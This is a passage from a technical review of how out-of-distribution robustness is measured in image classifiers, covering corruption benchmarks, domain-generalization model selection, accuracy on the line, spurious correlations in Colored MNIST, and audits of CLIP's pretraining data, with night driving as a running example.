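A method can resemble the test even when its settings were chosen properly. Researchers who use ImageNet-C, the benchmark of noise, blur and similar corruptions, often train on altered images but exclude the exact test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. Networks trained on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, but not on motion blur, did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, because overlaid copies look like blur. Training on changed colours gave no such benefit.

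To measure this kind of resemblance, they took a network trained with ordinary augmentation only and used its last hidden layer to turn each image x into a list of numbers, f̂(x). They then described an alteration t by the average change it makes to those numbers:

f(t) = E[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Two alterations are similar if their values of f are close together. To compare a training method a with a test corruption c, Mintun and colleagues sampled many alterations from the method and took the distance from the nearest one to the average of the corruption:

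MSD(a, c) = min over sampled t of ‖f(t) − E[f(c)]‖

They call this the minimal sample distance (MSD). They use the nearest alteration instead of the average one because a network can learn a corruption from a few examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained that noise. Xu found much the same with real street images, where the first 5,000 night images restored most of the lost performance.

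Mintun and colleagues then tried 512 combinations of nine simple alterations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally did better on corruptions that resembled their training images. A method could therefore succeed on ImageNet-C because its training images resemble the benchmark's 15 corruptions.

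To test this, they built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They made 30 new corruptions, including warps, noise and colour distortions, and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They matched the difficulty so that a network trained with ordinary augmentation had about the same error on both benchmarks. They also fixed their procedure before looking at the special methods' results. The table shows error rates in per cent and each method's gain over the ordinary network in percentage points.

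| Method | Change to the training images | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | crops and flips | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | a learned mix of common edits | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | a different artistic style | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | layers of simple edits | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
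| Patch Gaussian | noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | noise chosen to cause errors | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | distortion inside an image network | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | both | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its gain on the new corruptions. AugMix and Patch Gaussian score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about an eighth, a difference that could not have been predicted from their ImageNet-C scores.

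Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Two had higher error on the new set, by 1.1 and 0.1 points, and the other three had lower error, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. This is the best evidence in this section that gains can be specific to one benchmark.

The loss would probably have been smaller, though, if the researchers had picked new corruptions at random instead of looking for the least similar ones. Individual corruptions also have a large influence on the results. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%, while AugMix would still lead by about 3 points. Similarity between training images and corruptions doesn't explain every loss, since Stylized-ImageNet kept only a third of its gain even though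 its images look unlike any of the corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruptions like any other data, using some for development and a separate, dissimilar group for the final test. ImageNet-C's validation corruptions are too similar to its test corruptions for this purpose. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) cite the risk of overfitting to particular corruptions and include Mintun and colleagues' new set of corruptions in their experiments.

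### A similar test for simulated night

The same concern applies to detectors trained on daytime images that a program has converted to night. Such images improved Xu's day-trained detector, but Xu tested this only on night images from one dataset. The detector may have learned to handle darkness in general, or only night images that resemble the program's output.

To find out, researchers could collect images of several kinds of real night, such as lit city streets, unlit country roads, wet roads full of reflections, and glare from oncoming headlights. They would measure how much each kind differs from the converted images and select those that differ most. They would also match the difficulty, so that a detector trained only on daytime images did equally badly on the selected nights and on ordinary ones. If training on the converted images then added 6 points on ordinary nights but only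 1 point on the selected ones, most of the gain would have come from the converted images' resemblance to ordinary nights. A detector improved in some other way, such as by pretraining, would serve as a control.

Measuring the distance would be difficult. The formula for f(t) compares an image with an altered version of itself, and the GPS-matched pairs in Dark Zurich and ACDC only approximate this. More seriously, Mintun and colleagues found little correlation between distance and error for some corruptions, including brightness. They suspect their features represent brightness poorly because it already varies so much between ordinary images. Since darkness is the most obvious property of night, researchers would need to check that the measure predicts errors at night before using it to select test images.

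### Fitting to the images, and fitting to night

The best-known evidence against the critique comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell, but the models largely kept their ranking. If years of choosing models by their scores on the original images had mainly favored models that happened to do well on those images, the ranking should have changed much more.

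This is good evidence about whether a method happens to suit particular images, the first of the two ways a gain can mislead. It is weaker evidence about the second, because Recht and colleagues tried to collect the same kind of images again. Mintun and colleagues make this distinction when they call for a test set of corruptions as well as a test set of images. It is much easier to fit a method to the 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, or the four styles in PACS, than to the many thousands of test images in ImageNet. For night driving, filming new laps of Zurich with the same camera would be the equivalent of the ImageNet replication. Filming another city with another camera would test whether a gain extends beyond Zurich.

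A carmaker might also fairly reply that it wants its system fitted to night because the system will have to work at night. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a few, and they suggest new hospitals and new cities as more realistic tests. If the carmaker has labelled night images from roads in the places where it will sell the car, using them to choose settings is ordinary validation, provided it keeps other night images for the final test.

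However, the carmaker's score would then be evidence about those roads at night. It would not support a claim about fog, and it would support a claim about night in other countries only if the images included those countries. Fitting to night in general also differs from fitting to the few evenings on which someone recorded a benchmark. The developer of a tumour classifier, by contrast, usually can't collect slides from every future hospital customer in advance, so a benchmark that keeps the test hospital out of both training and tuning is closer to actual use.

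### Several test domains and hidden labels

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that DomainBed still lets researchers fit methods to the test domain. A researcher who knows how a method behaves on that domain can narrow the range of settings before the random search begins. DomainBed also allows different settings for each test domain.

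Like Zhang and colleagues with NICO++, Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several domains. To see how much this helps, they compared oracle selection, which uses test-domain data, with selection on training-domain validation data, and treated the difference in test accuracy as leakage. They then used oracle selection to choose a single model for one, two or three test domains at once.

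| Test domains | Leakage, one domain | Leakage, two domains | Leakage, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Adding test domains could not increase leakage, since one model chosen for three domains can't beat the best model for each, so only the size of the leakage is informative. With one test domain, oracle selection added at most about 1.3 points, which is too little to explain a gain of 5 points but enough to reverse the order of many methods in a typical results table. Using more domains for testing also leaves fewer for training, unless someone builds larger datasets.

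Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods with up to two test domains per model. They also changed the pretraining, because pretrained networks may already have learned from images like the test images. The table compares ERM with four of the other methods. SWAD averages many versions of the network from one training run, and Fishr looks for features that hold across domains. RSC and SagNet appeared earlier in OoD-Bench. The scores are average accuracies over five datasets, with each method's rank among the ten in brackets.

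| Method | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |

Fishr and SagNet lost their small leads over ERM, as the critique predicts. SWAD kept its 3.3-point lead with ResNet-50 and still led by 2.0 points with a different kind of network, so at least one gain survived a substantial change in the test. The ranks exaggerate the changes among the other methods, since only 0.4 points separate second from seventh place in the last column.

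The new pretraining may have caused most of the changes in ranking, so they are not evidence for using several test domains in particular. Three of the five datasets have only four domains, and on those Yu and colleagues still tested on one domain at a time. They also tried fewer settings than DomainBed does.

Another remedy is for the organisers to hide the test labels. Researchers submit predictions, and a server returns a score. This stops researchers from training on the test set, but they still learn something about it from each score, so the organisers also have to limit the number of submissions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding a little random noise to each reported accuracy, which makes small, accidental improvements harder to exploit. None of these measures helps if the hidden images all show the same few streets, because a method can still suit those streets better than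 others.

### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods on the old splits. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) ranks its method on PACS and two similar datasets, mostly against scores copied from earlier papers. It lists plain ERM at 85.5% on PACS, behind CORAL (86.2%) and SagNet (86.3%) but ahead of IRM, Group DRO and several others. A new method that reached 87% would lead this group, but by less than some of the tuning effects described above.

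Copied scores can also be hard to reproduce. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares published results with the researchers' own reruns. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four locations, CORAL beat ERM 47.6% to 46.1% in the published results but lost 41.6% to 49.0% in the reruns. On OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four styles, CORAL's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had little reason to get the best results from CORAL. TerraIncognita results also fluctuate so much that Yu and colleagues left the dataset out of their new rankings. Even so, CORAL's published 1.5-point lead on TerraIncognita was not a reliable finding, since it became a 7.4-point deficit in the reruns.

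Other recent work confirms that ERM is hard to beat but gives different explanations. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes the ERM++ developers' claim that their more heavily tuned version of ERM outperforms all recent leading methods on DomainBed, which supports the idea that the baselines were weak. But if the developers chose their improvements by DomainBed scores, ERM++ may be fitted to those datasets and would need the same tests on new data as any other method.

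Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, blame the theory instead, arguing that most methods' guarantees hold only under unrealistic assumptions, such as a large and diverse supply of training domains. ERM on pooled data is not always the best choice either. The paper on posterior drift proves that if the right answer for the same input differs between domains, a model that is also given the domain can do better.

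The largest of these re-evaluations covers systems that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* whether reported progress in this area is an artefact of inconsistent testing. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets, training 7,402 networks. They used the same splits for every method, tried each method's default settings and ten random combinations of settings, and chose among these by training-domain validation. The table gives accuracies for ERM and two of the specialised methods. MOOSA adds side tasks, such as predicting one signal from another, and MBCD drops some signals during training and learns from an averaged copy of the network.

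| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens, video and sound | 59.78 | 63.76 | 64.87 | 71.05 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.93 | 70.95 | 70.17 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions, vibration and sound | 69.90 | 78.23 | 69.14 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment in other collections, video, sound and text | 65.63 | 66.60 | 62.34 | 75.22 |

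Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently the best. The second conclusion is right. MBCD, for example, had the best average in the kitchens but did worse than ERM on motor faults and on sentiment. Earlier work mostly tested action recognition, so we would expect this pattern from a method that suited the usual benchmarks better than the general problem.

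The first conclusion is more pessimistic than their own results justify. They report ten comparisons of models trained on several domains, counting each combination of signals on the two action datasets separately. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten, MOOSA by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Eight of the ten use the same two action datasets, so they are not independent, and MOOSA's 1.0-point lead on sentiment could be chance. But its largest gain came on motor faults, a task far from action recognition, and fitting to the usual action splits can't easily explain that gain. Even there, MOOSA remained more than 21 points below a model trained on the test domain.

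## Studies of many models, and the theory of what a shift can reveal

A method that raises accuracy at night may have made the model better at handling darkness or better in general. The augmentations that Jeon and colleagues tested, for example, helped even when the training and test sets had the same distribution. To tell these effects apart, researchers score hundreds of models on an ID test set and an OOD test set, plot each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, and fit a line. The line gives the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given ID accuracy.

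### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the lines to the 78 models trained in the standard way. Four of the test sets contained photographs or video frames that other researchers had collected differently from ImageNet. The squared correlation, r², is 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, the replication by Recht and colleagues, and 0.95, 0.95 and 0.83 for the other three.

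Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the design to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and to more kinds of shift. The table gives some of their results.

| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A newly collected set of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
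| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Rendered household objects | Other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks without pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

They fitted the lines on a transformed scale:

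Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve, and brings the points much closer to a line. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution moved its point along the line but not off it.

Older theory gave only a loose bound, |acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ d, where d is a distance between the two distributions. The models' accuracies could have been scattered anywhere within that bound, so it was a surprise that they fell close to a line. Miller and colleagues concluded that improving ID accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy on such shifts, but they left open whether this is the best way to improve it.

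The high R² values partly reflect how varied the models were. When a study includes both old classifiers and modern networks, their accuracies differ by tens of points, so deviations of a point or two hardly affect R². But those deviations matter to a buyer comparing two modern networks with almost the same ID accuracy. None of the tests in the table compares day with night. The closest are altered brightness and re-rendered lighting, which don't add headlights or hide a pedestrian in the dark.

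### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the line to define effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts. If β(x) is the prediction for a model with ID accuracy x, the effective robustness of model f is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Suppose that the line for car recognisers with 80% to 90% accuracy by day is β(x) = 60 + 1.5(x − 80), a made-up example that skips the transformation. A recogniser scores 80% by day and 60% at night. Its developers switch to a larger network, which scores 86% by day and 69% at night. Night accuracy has risen by 9 points, and the gap between day and night has shrunk from 20 points to 17. But β(86) = 69, so the larger network's effective robustness, ρ, is zero, and it does no better at night than the line predicts from its daytime accuracy. If it had scored 73% at night, ρ would be 4 points.

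A carmaker would still want the larger network, because it gains 9 points at night. Effective robustness only shows whether the network's better overall performance is enough to explain that gain.

A worse model can also have positive effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested models trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations chosen to cause errors. In one video test, which scored each model on its worst result among neighbouring frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet ResNet-50 models trained this way scored on average 8.5 points lower on the same frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. Their OOD accuracy was high only relative to what their low ID accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a method is applied to a given model, and they want both measures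 to be positive.

Few methods achieved this. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data. The next section covers explanations based on their pretraining. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial changes such as noise and blur predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. A detector's success on software-made night images therefore does not establish its effective robustness on real ones.

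The line also cannot replace an experiment that changes the training data, because Miller and colleagues fitted their lines mostly to models that shared a training distribution. In Hashemi and colleagues' wildlife test, the model trained only on day images scored slightly higher by day than the model trained on both day and night images, but far lower at night. A detector's day score is therefore a poor guide to its night score if the buyer doesn't know how many night images it was trained on.

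### Where the line breaks down or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy on the tissue slides in WILDS. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Strong augmentation reduced it considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. A hospital that chose a model by ID accuracy alone could therefore get one that does no better than chance on its own slides.

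*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), by Damien Teney and colleagues, reports cases where models with higher ID accuracy do worse OOD. Earlier researchers had attributed the lack of such results to real benchmarks containing only mild shifts. Teney and colleagues argue that the choice of models may also be responsible. If researchers train every model with ERM and keep only those with the best ID scores, they discard models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy, and so could miss an inverse relation.

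Wrong labels can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies training data with mislabelled examples and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer. To fit a mislabelled image, a model has to use something other than the object, such as a pattern in the background. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on ID data but a lot once the backgrounds change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions and demonstrate the reversal on Colored MNIST and the satellite images. Driving data could meet the same conditions, since Sakaridis and colleagues found severe labelling errors in BDD100K's night images.

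Even a clear line doesn't show why accuracy fell. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the fall to OOD test sets having a larger share of images that models find confusing. Suppose that 10% of the ID images and 40% of the OOD images are hard. A model that gets 95% of easy images and 50% of hard ones right scores 90.5% ID and 77% OOD. A better model, with 97% and 60%, scores 93.3% and 82.2%. Both models lose more than 10 points and the better one scores higher on both tests, even though each model's accuracy on easy images and on hard images is the same in both tests. The paper links some of the confusion to spurious correlations, such as ships with a sea background, so difficulty and spurious correlations can overlap as explanations.

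### Colored MNIST, step by step

Spurious correlations ought to produce an inverse relation, because relying on them raises accuracy where they hold and lowers it where they fail. In Colored MNIST, which was built to show this, the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit belongs to the group 0–4 or 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, so a model that classifies every digit correctly by shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also tinted red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

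With equal numbers of images from the two training domains, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time. If the errors of colour and shape are independent, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of training images. Shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. The best rule for the training distribution is therefore to always follow colour, even when shape points to a different label. ERM favours rules like this one, which scores 85% on new ID images and 10% on the test, where guessing would score 50%.

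Some models may use both features. Suppose that a model follows colour on a randomly chosen share k of the images and shape on the rest. Its accuracies in per cent are

acc_ID = 75 + 10k

acc_OOD = 75 − 65k

With k = 0.5, the model scores 80% ID and 42.5% OOD, which is below chance. Each point of ID accuracy it gains by using colour lowers its OOD accuracy by 6.5 points. A plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for models with different values of k would slope steeply downwards.

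This also explains a result from DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz test on each of the three domains in turn. In two of the tests, the reversed domain is in the training data, so colour agrees with the label about half the time overall. ERM then does better to follow shape and should score about 75%. In the third test, the reversed domain is held out, and ERM should score about 10%. These scores average to about 53%, which is near chance even though each score is far from it, and close to the 52.0% that ERM reached with training-domain validation.

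### The case against many benchmarks

On most benchmarks, however, ERM does about as well as the methods designed to remove spurious correlations. These results cast doubt on the idea behind IRM and related methods, which is that models become robust by learning causes instead of correlations. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the results with that idea.

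Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in many benchmarks, spurious correlations do not change in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. Such a benchmark cannot show the benefit of removing those correlations, and they call it misspecified for that purpose.

The reasoning starts by separating features whose link to the label is the same in every domain from features whose link varies. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) set out such a causal model in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. Stable features z_c determine the label y, and the label influences spurious features z_e in a way that varies between domains. The predictor receives only an input made from both, x = h(z_c, z_e).

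A medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) fits this model well. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The state of the lung is the stable feature, and the tube is the spurious one. A program that looks for tubes will do well on treated patients but miss undiagnosed ones.

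A test can reveal such reliance only if the spurious link changes enough that using it lowers accuracy. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper that preceded the main one, states that the correlation must reverse in the test data or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. A version of Colored MNIST with different test sets shows how large the change must be. The training data stay as before, and q is the fraction of test images whose colour agrees with the label.

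| q | Model that follows colour | Model that follows shape | OOD points per ID point gained by using colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (no shift) | 85% | 75% | +1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | +0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | −1.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | −6.5 |

In the second row, the link between colour and label has weakened, so there is a real distribution shift. The model that uses colour is still more accurate, and a method that successfully removed colour would score 5 points below ERM. The ranking reverses only when q falls below 75%, the accuracy of shape, which is also where the slope in the last column turns negative.

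Salaudeen and colleagues treat accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, as a warning sign. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that this correlation should not appear when the conditions hold. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, as listed for ICLR 2026, describes these conditions as necessary and sufficient.

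They then audited leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few meet their standard. Miller and colleagues' R² of 0.984 for the satellite images is an example of the pattern they object to. They also tested the online comments and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too. This fits Koh and colleagues' results, in which special methods clearly beat ERM only on those comments, although reweighting the rare groups could also explain the gains.

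Salaudeen and colleagues recommend giving priority to datasets without accuracy on the line when testing robustness to spurious correlations. They also recommend reporting results for each dataset separately, since an average can hide the informative ones, as it does for the three Colored MNIST domains, and choosing among models with validation data that reflects the intended use. To build new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change an established correlation without anyone designing the change.

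### Reversals hidden inside a test set

A test set can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a search method, OODSelect, to find groups of such examples. They used models trained on data from one setting and tested on another. On widely used benchmarks, these groups sometimes made up more than half of the OOD test set.

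A search for groups of images on which models with higher overall accuracy do worse will usually find some. In Colored MNIST's training distribution, for example, 15% of images have a colour that disagrees with their label. Models that use colour more have higher ID accuracy overall but lower accuracy on these images, even without a shift. A small group with this inverse relation is therefore weak evidence about a benchmark, but a group that contains most of the test images is harder to dismiss. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, so that images which are merely difficult would not count as evidence of spurious correlations. Running the same search on an ID test set would help show how large such groups can become without a shift.

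Taori and colleagues' results on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, also show how much the choice of images matters. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A, and accuracy began to rise steeply only above the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to choose the photographs.

### Lighting as a spurious feature

In the usual day-to-night experiment, all training images show daytime scenes. A model trained on them can't learn to use lighting to tell a lorry from a car, because the lighting is the same for both. The model may still fail at night, but not because it learned to associate darkness with cars.

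Suppose instead that the training set has equal numbers of lorries and cars, with 85% of the lorries photographed by day and 85% of the cars at night. A program that labels every daytime photo "lorry" and every night photo "car" would be right 85% of the time. Networks can recognise real vehicles much more accurately than that, so a trained network would probably rely on lighting mainly when the vehicle is small or blurred.

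To expose the program that looks only at the light, researchers need a night test with mostly lorries. If lorries made up 85% of the images, the program would score 15%. New night images from the same roads would not reveal the problem, because if 85% of them still show cars, the program scores 85% again. A city that moved its lorry deliveries from day to night would provide the kind of natural intervention that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend. A night test reveals reliance on lighting as a spurious correlation only if lighting was correlated with the label in training and that correlation changes enough in the test.

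The same reasoning applies to the time-of-day test that Koh and colleagues ran on BDD100K. If bicycles are rarer at night in both the training and test images, a model that has learned this pattern can use it to improve its test accuracy. The 89.7% accuracy on images taken outside daytime is therefore not evidence that the model ignores lighting.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) supports a broader meaning of "reliance". In one experiment, a model learned to predict gender from pictures of people who all had black hair, so hair colour carried no information about gender. The model still became less confident when everyone in the test had grey hair. In a second experiment, hair colour was correlated with gender in training, and when the test reversed the correlation, the model's predictions reversed too. The paper counts both as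 spurious correlations. By that definition, a day-trained model that fails at night relies on daylight, even though daylight never helped it choose between labels.

The remedy depends on this difference. Xu's detector improved with a few thousand night images, as one would expect if darkness was merely unfamiliar. A model that has learned to associate darkness with cars needs night images of lorries, because it could keep that association after training on any number of night images that mostly show cars.

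### What a critic can deny

The causal model fits chest tubes better than lighting. Salaudeen and Koyejo assume that every training and test domain comes from the same process, in which the label influences the spurious features. A diagnosis leads to a chest tube, but the label "lorry" doesn't influence the lighting, and the two are correlated because of delivery schedules. The formula x = h(z_c, z_e) also uses the same h in every domain, whereas a camera at night may not record a vehicle's bodywork at all. A model can then do badly at night without relying on anything spurious, because the stable features are missing from the image.

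A critic can also argue that accuracy on the line does not show that a benchmark is misspecified. Suppose that every model in a study follows colour on a fifth of the Colored MNIST images, and that the models differ only in how well they read shapes. A model whose shape reading agrees with the label 55% of the time scores 61% ID and 46% OOD, and one that agrees 75% of the time scores 77% and 62%. All such models lie on a straight upward line, with OOD accuracy 15 points below ID accuracy, although colour reverses in the OOD test and harms all of them. A model that used only shape would score 75% on both tests and lie 15 points above that line. The benchmark could reveal the benefit of ignoring colour only if the study included such a model. The conclusion of an audit therefore depends on which models the auditors trained, which is close to Teney and colleagues' point about the selection of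 models.

The absence of a line is no safer a guide to a benchmark's quality. Stanford HAI describes benchmarks without accuracy on the line as well-specified and able to identify reliable algorithms, but a weak correlation can have other causes, including the mislabelled data that Sanyal and colleagues studied. On the tissue slides, models with the same ID accuracy differed by up to 45 points OOD, and Koh and colleagues' results on the same slides varied so much between training runs that it was hard to rank the methods. Choosing datasets by the absence of a line could therefore favour noisy ones. It would be better to identify the spurious feature, measure its link to the label in the ID and OOD sets, and check that a model trained without it does better OOD.

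Researchers also disagree about what benchmarks are for. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that occur in real applications. If spurious links mostly persist there, accuracy on the line is a real property of those applications, and a carmaker is right to use the more accurate model. A reversal from 85% to 10% may never happen on a real road. Salaudeen and colleagues have a strong reply for medicine, where patients without a chest tube most need the diagnosis, even if they are too few to affect the average. For driving, the choice depends on how often the link fails and what happens when it does.

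Even a well-designed reversal tests only the link its designers thought of. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) points out that Waterbirds, a popular benchmark, tests only for reliance on the background, while real images contain several shortcuts at once. Reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. If most night images now show lorries, but the lorries are still mostly on motorways, a model can stop using darkness as a cue and use the crash barriers instead.

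## Audits of what pretrained models have already seen

Whether night images are out of distribution depends on the training data, and many of the models described so far were trained in two stages. Their developers took a network pretrained on a large general collection of images and then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on data for the task. A benchmark's split usually controls only the fine-tuning data. For example, Hashemi and colleagues fine-tuned their "day-only" wildlife model on 3,176 daytime photographs, but it started as a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may contain night scenes. Pretraining helped little in this case, since the model hardly worked at night.

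It is less certain that a test is new to a model pretrained on images from the web. ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, is new to a network trained on ImageNet, because that training set is almost entirely photographs. But it may not be new to a network trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that includes millions of drawings. Night scenes may not be new to such a network either, since people often post photos of them online.

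Most audits study CLIP, because researchers can train open versions of it on LAION and control the training data. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase, so it needs no training on the benchmark.

### Three meanings of "already seen"

The claim that a model has already seen a test can mean three things:

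- *The test images* were in the pretraining data.
- *Similar images* were, such as another pencil sketch of a dog.
- *The condition* was, such as sketches of any kind of object.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) draws much the same distinction for language models. Its loosest level requires the leaked data and the test to come from roughly the same distribution, as two random halves of one benchmark would. This requirement is stricter than the third claim here, because a web collection can contain millions of drawings but none in the style of ImageNet-Sketch.

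The first claim makes a score least trustworthy, because the model may have memorised the answers and could do worse on new sketches. If only the third is true, the score fairly measures how well the model handles sketches but isn't good evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

### Removing images that resemble the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined the first two claims. LAION-400M contained near duplicates (copies that differ at most by a small shift or crop) of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches and 35% of sketches with no close counterpart. Even if copying caused that whole difference, it would add only about one point to overall accuracy, too little to explain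 a high score.

The difference does suggest that similar images help, but it is only a correlation. An odd drawing of a snail may have few counterparts on the web and also be hard to recognise. The researchers therefore removed similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings f, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction:

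s(x, t) = ⟨f(x), f(t)⟩ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(t)‖)

For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6. The remaining training set is still huge, but it is no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is.

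They started with about 201 million images from LAION-400M, without its internal duplicates, and ImageNet's training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic depictions of ImageNet's classes.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
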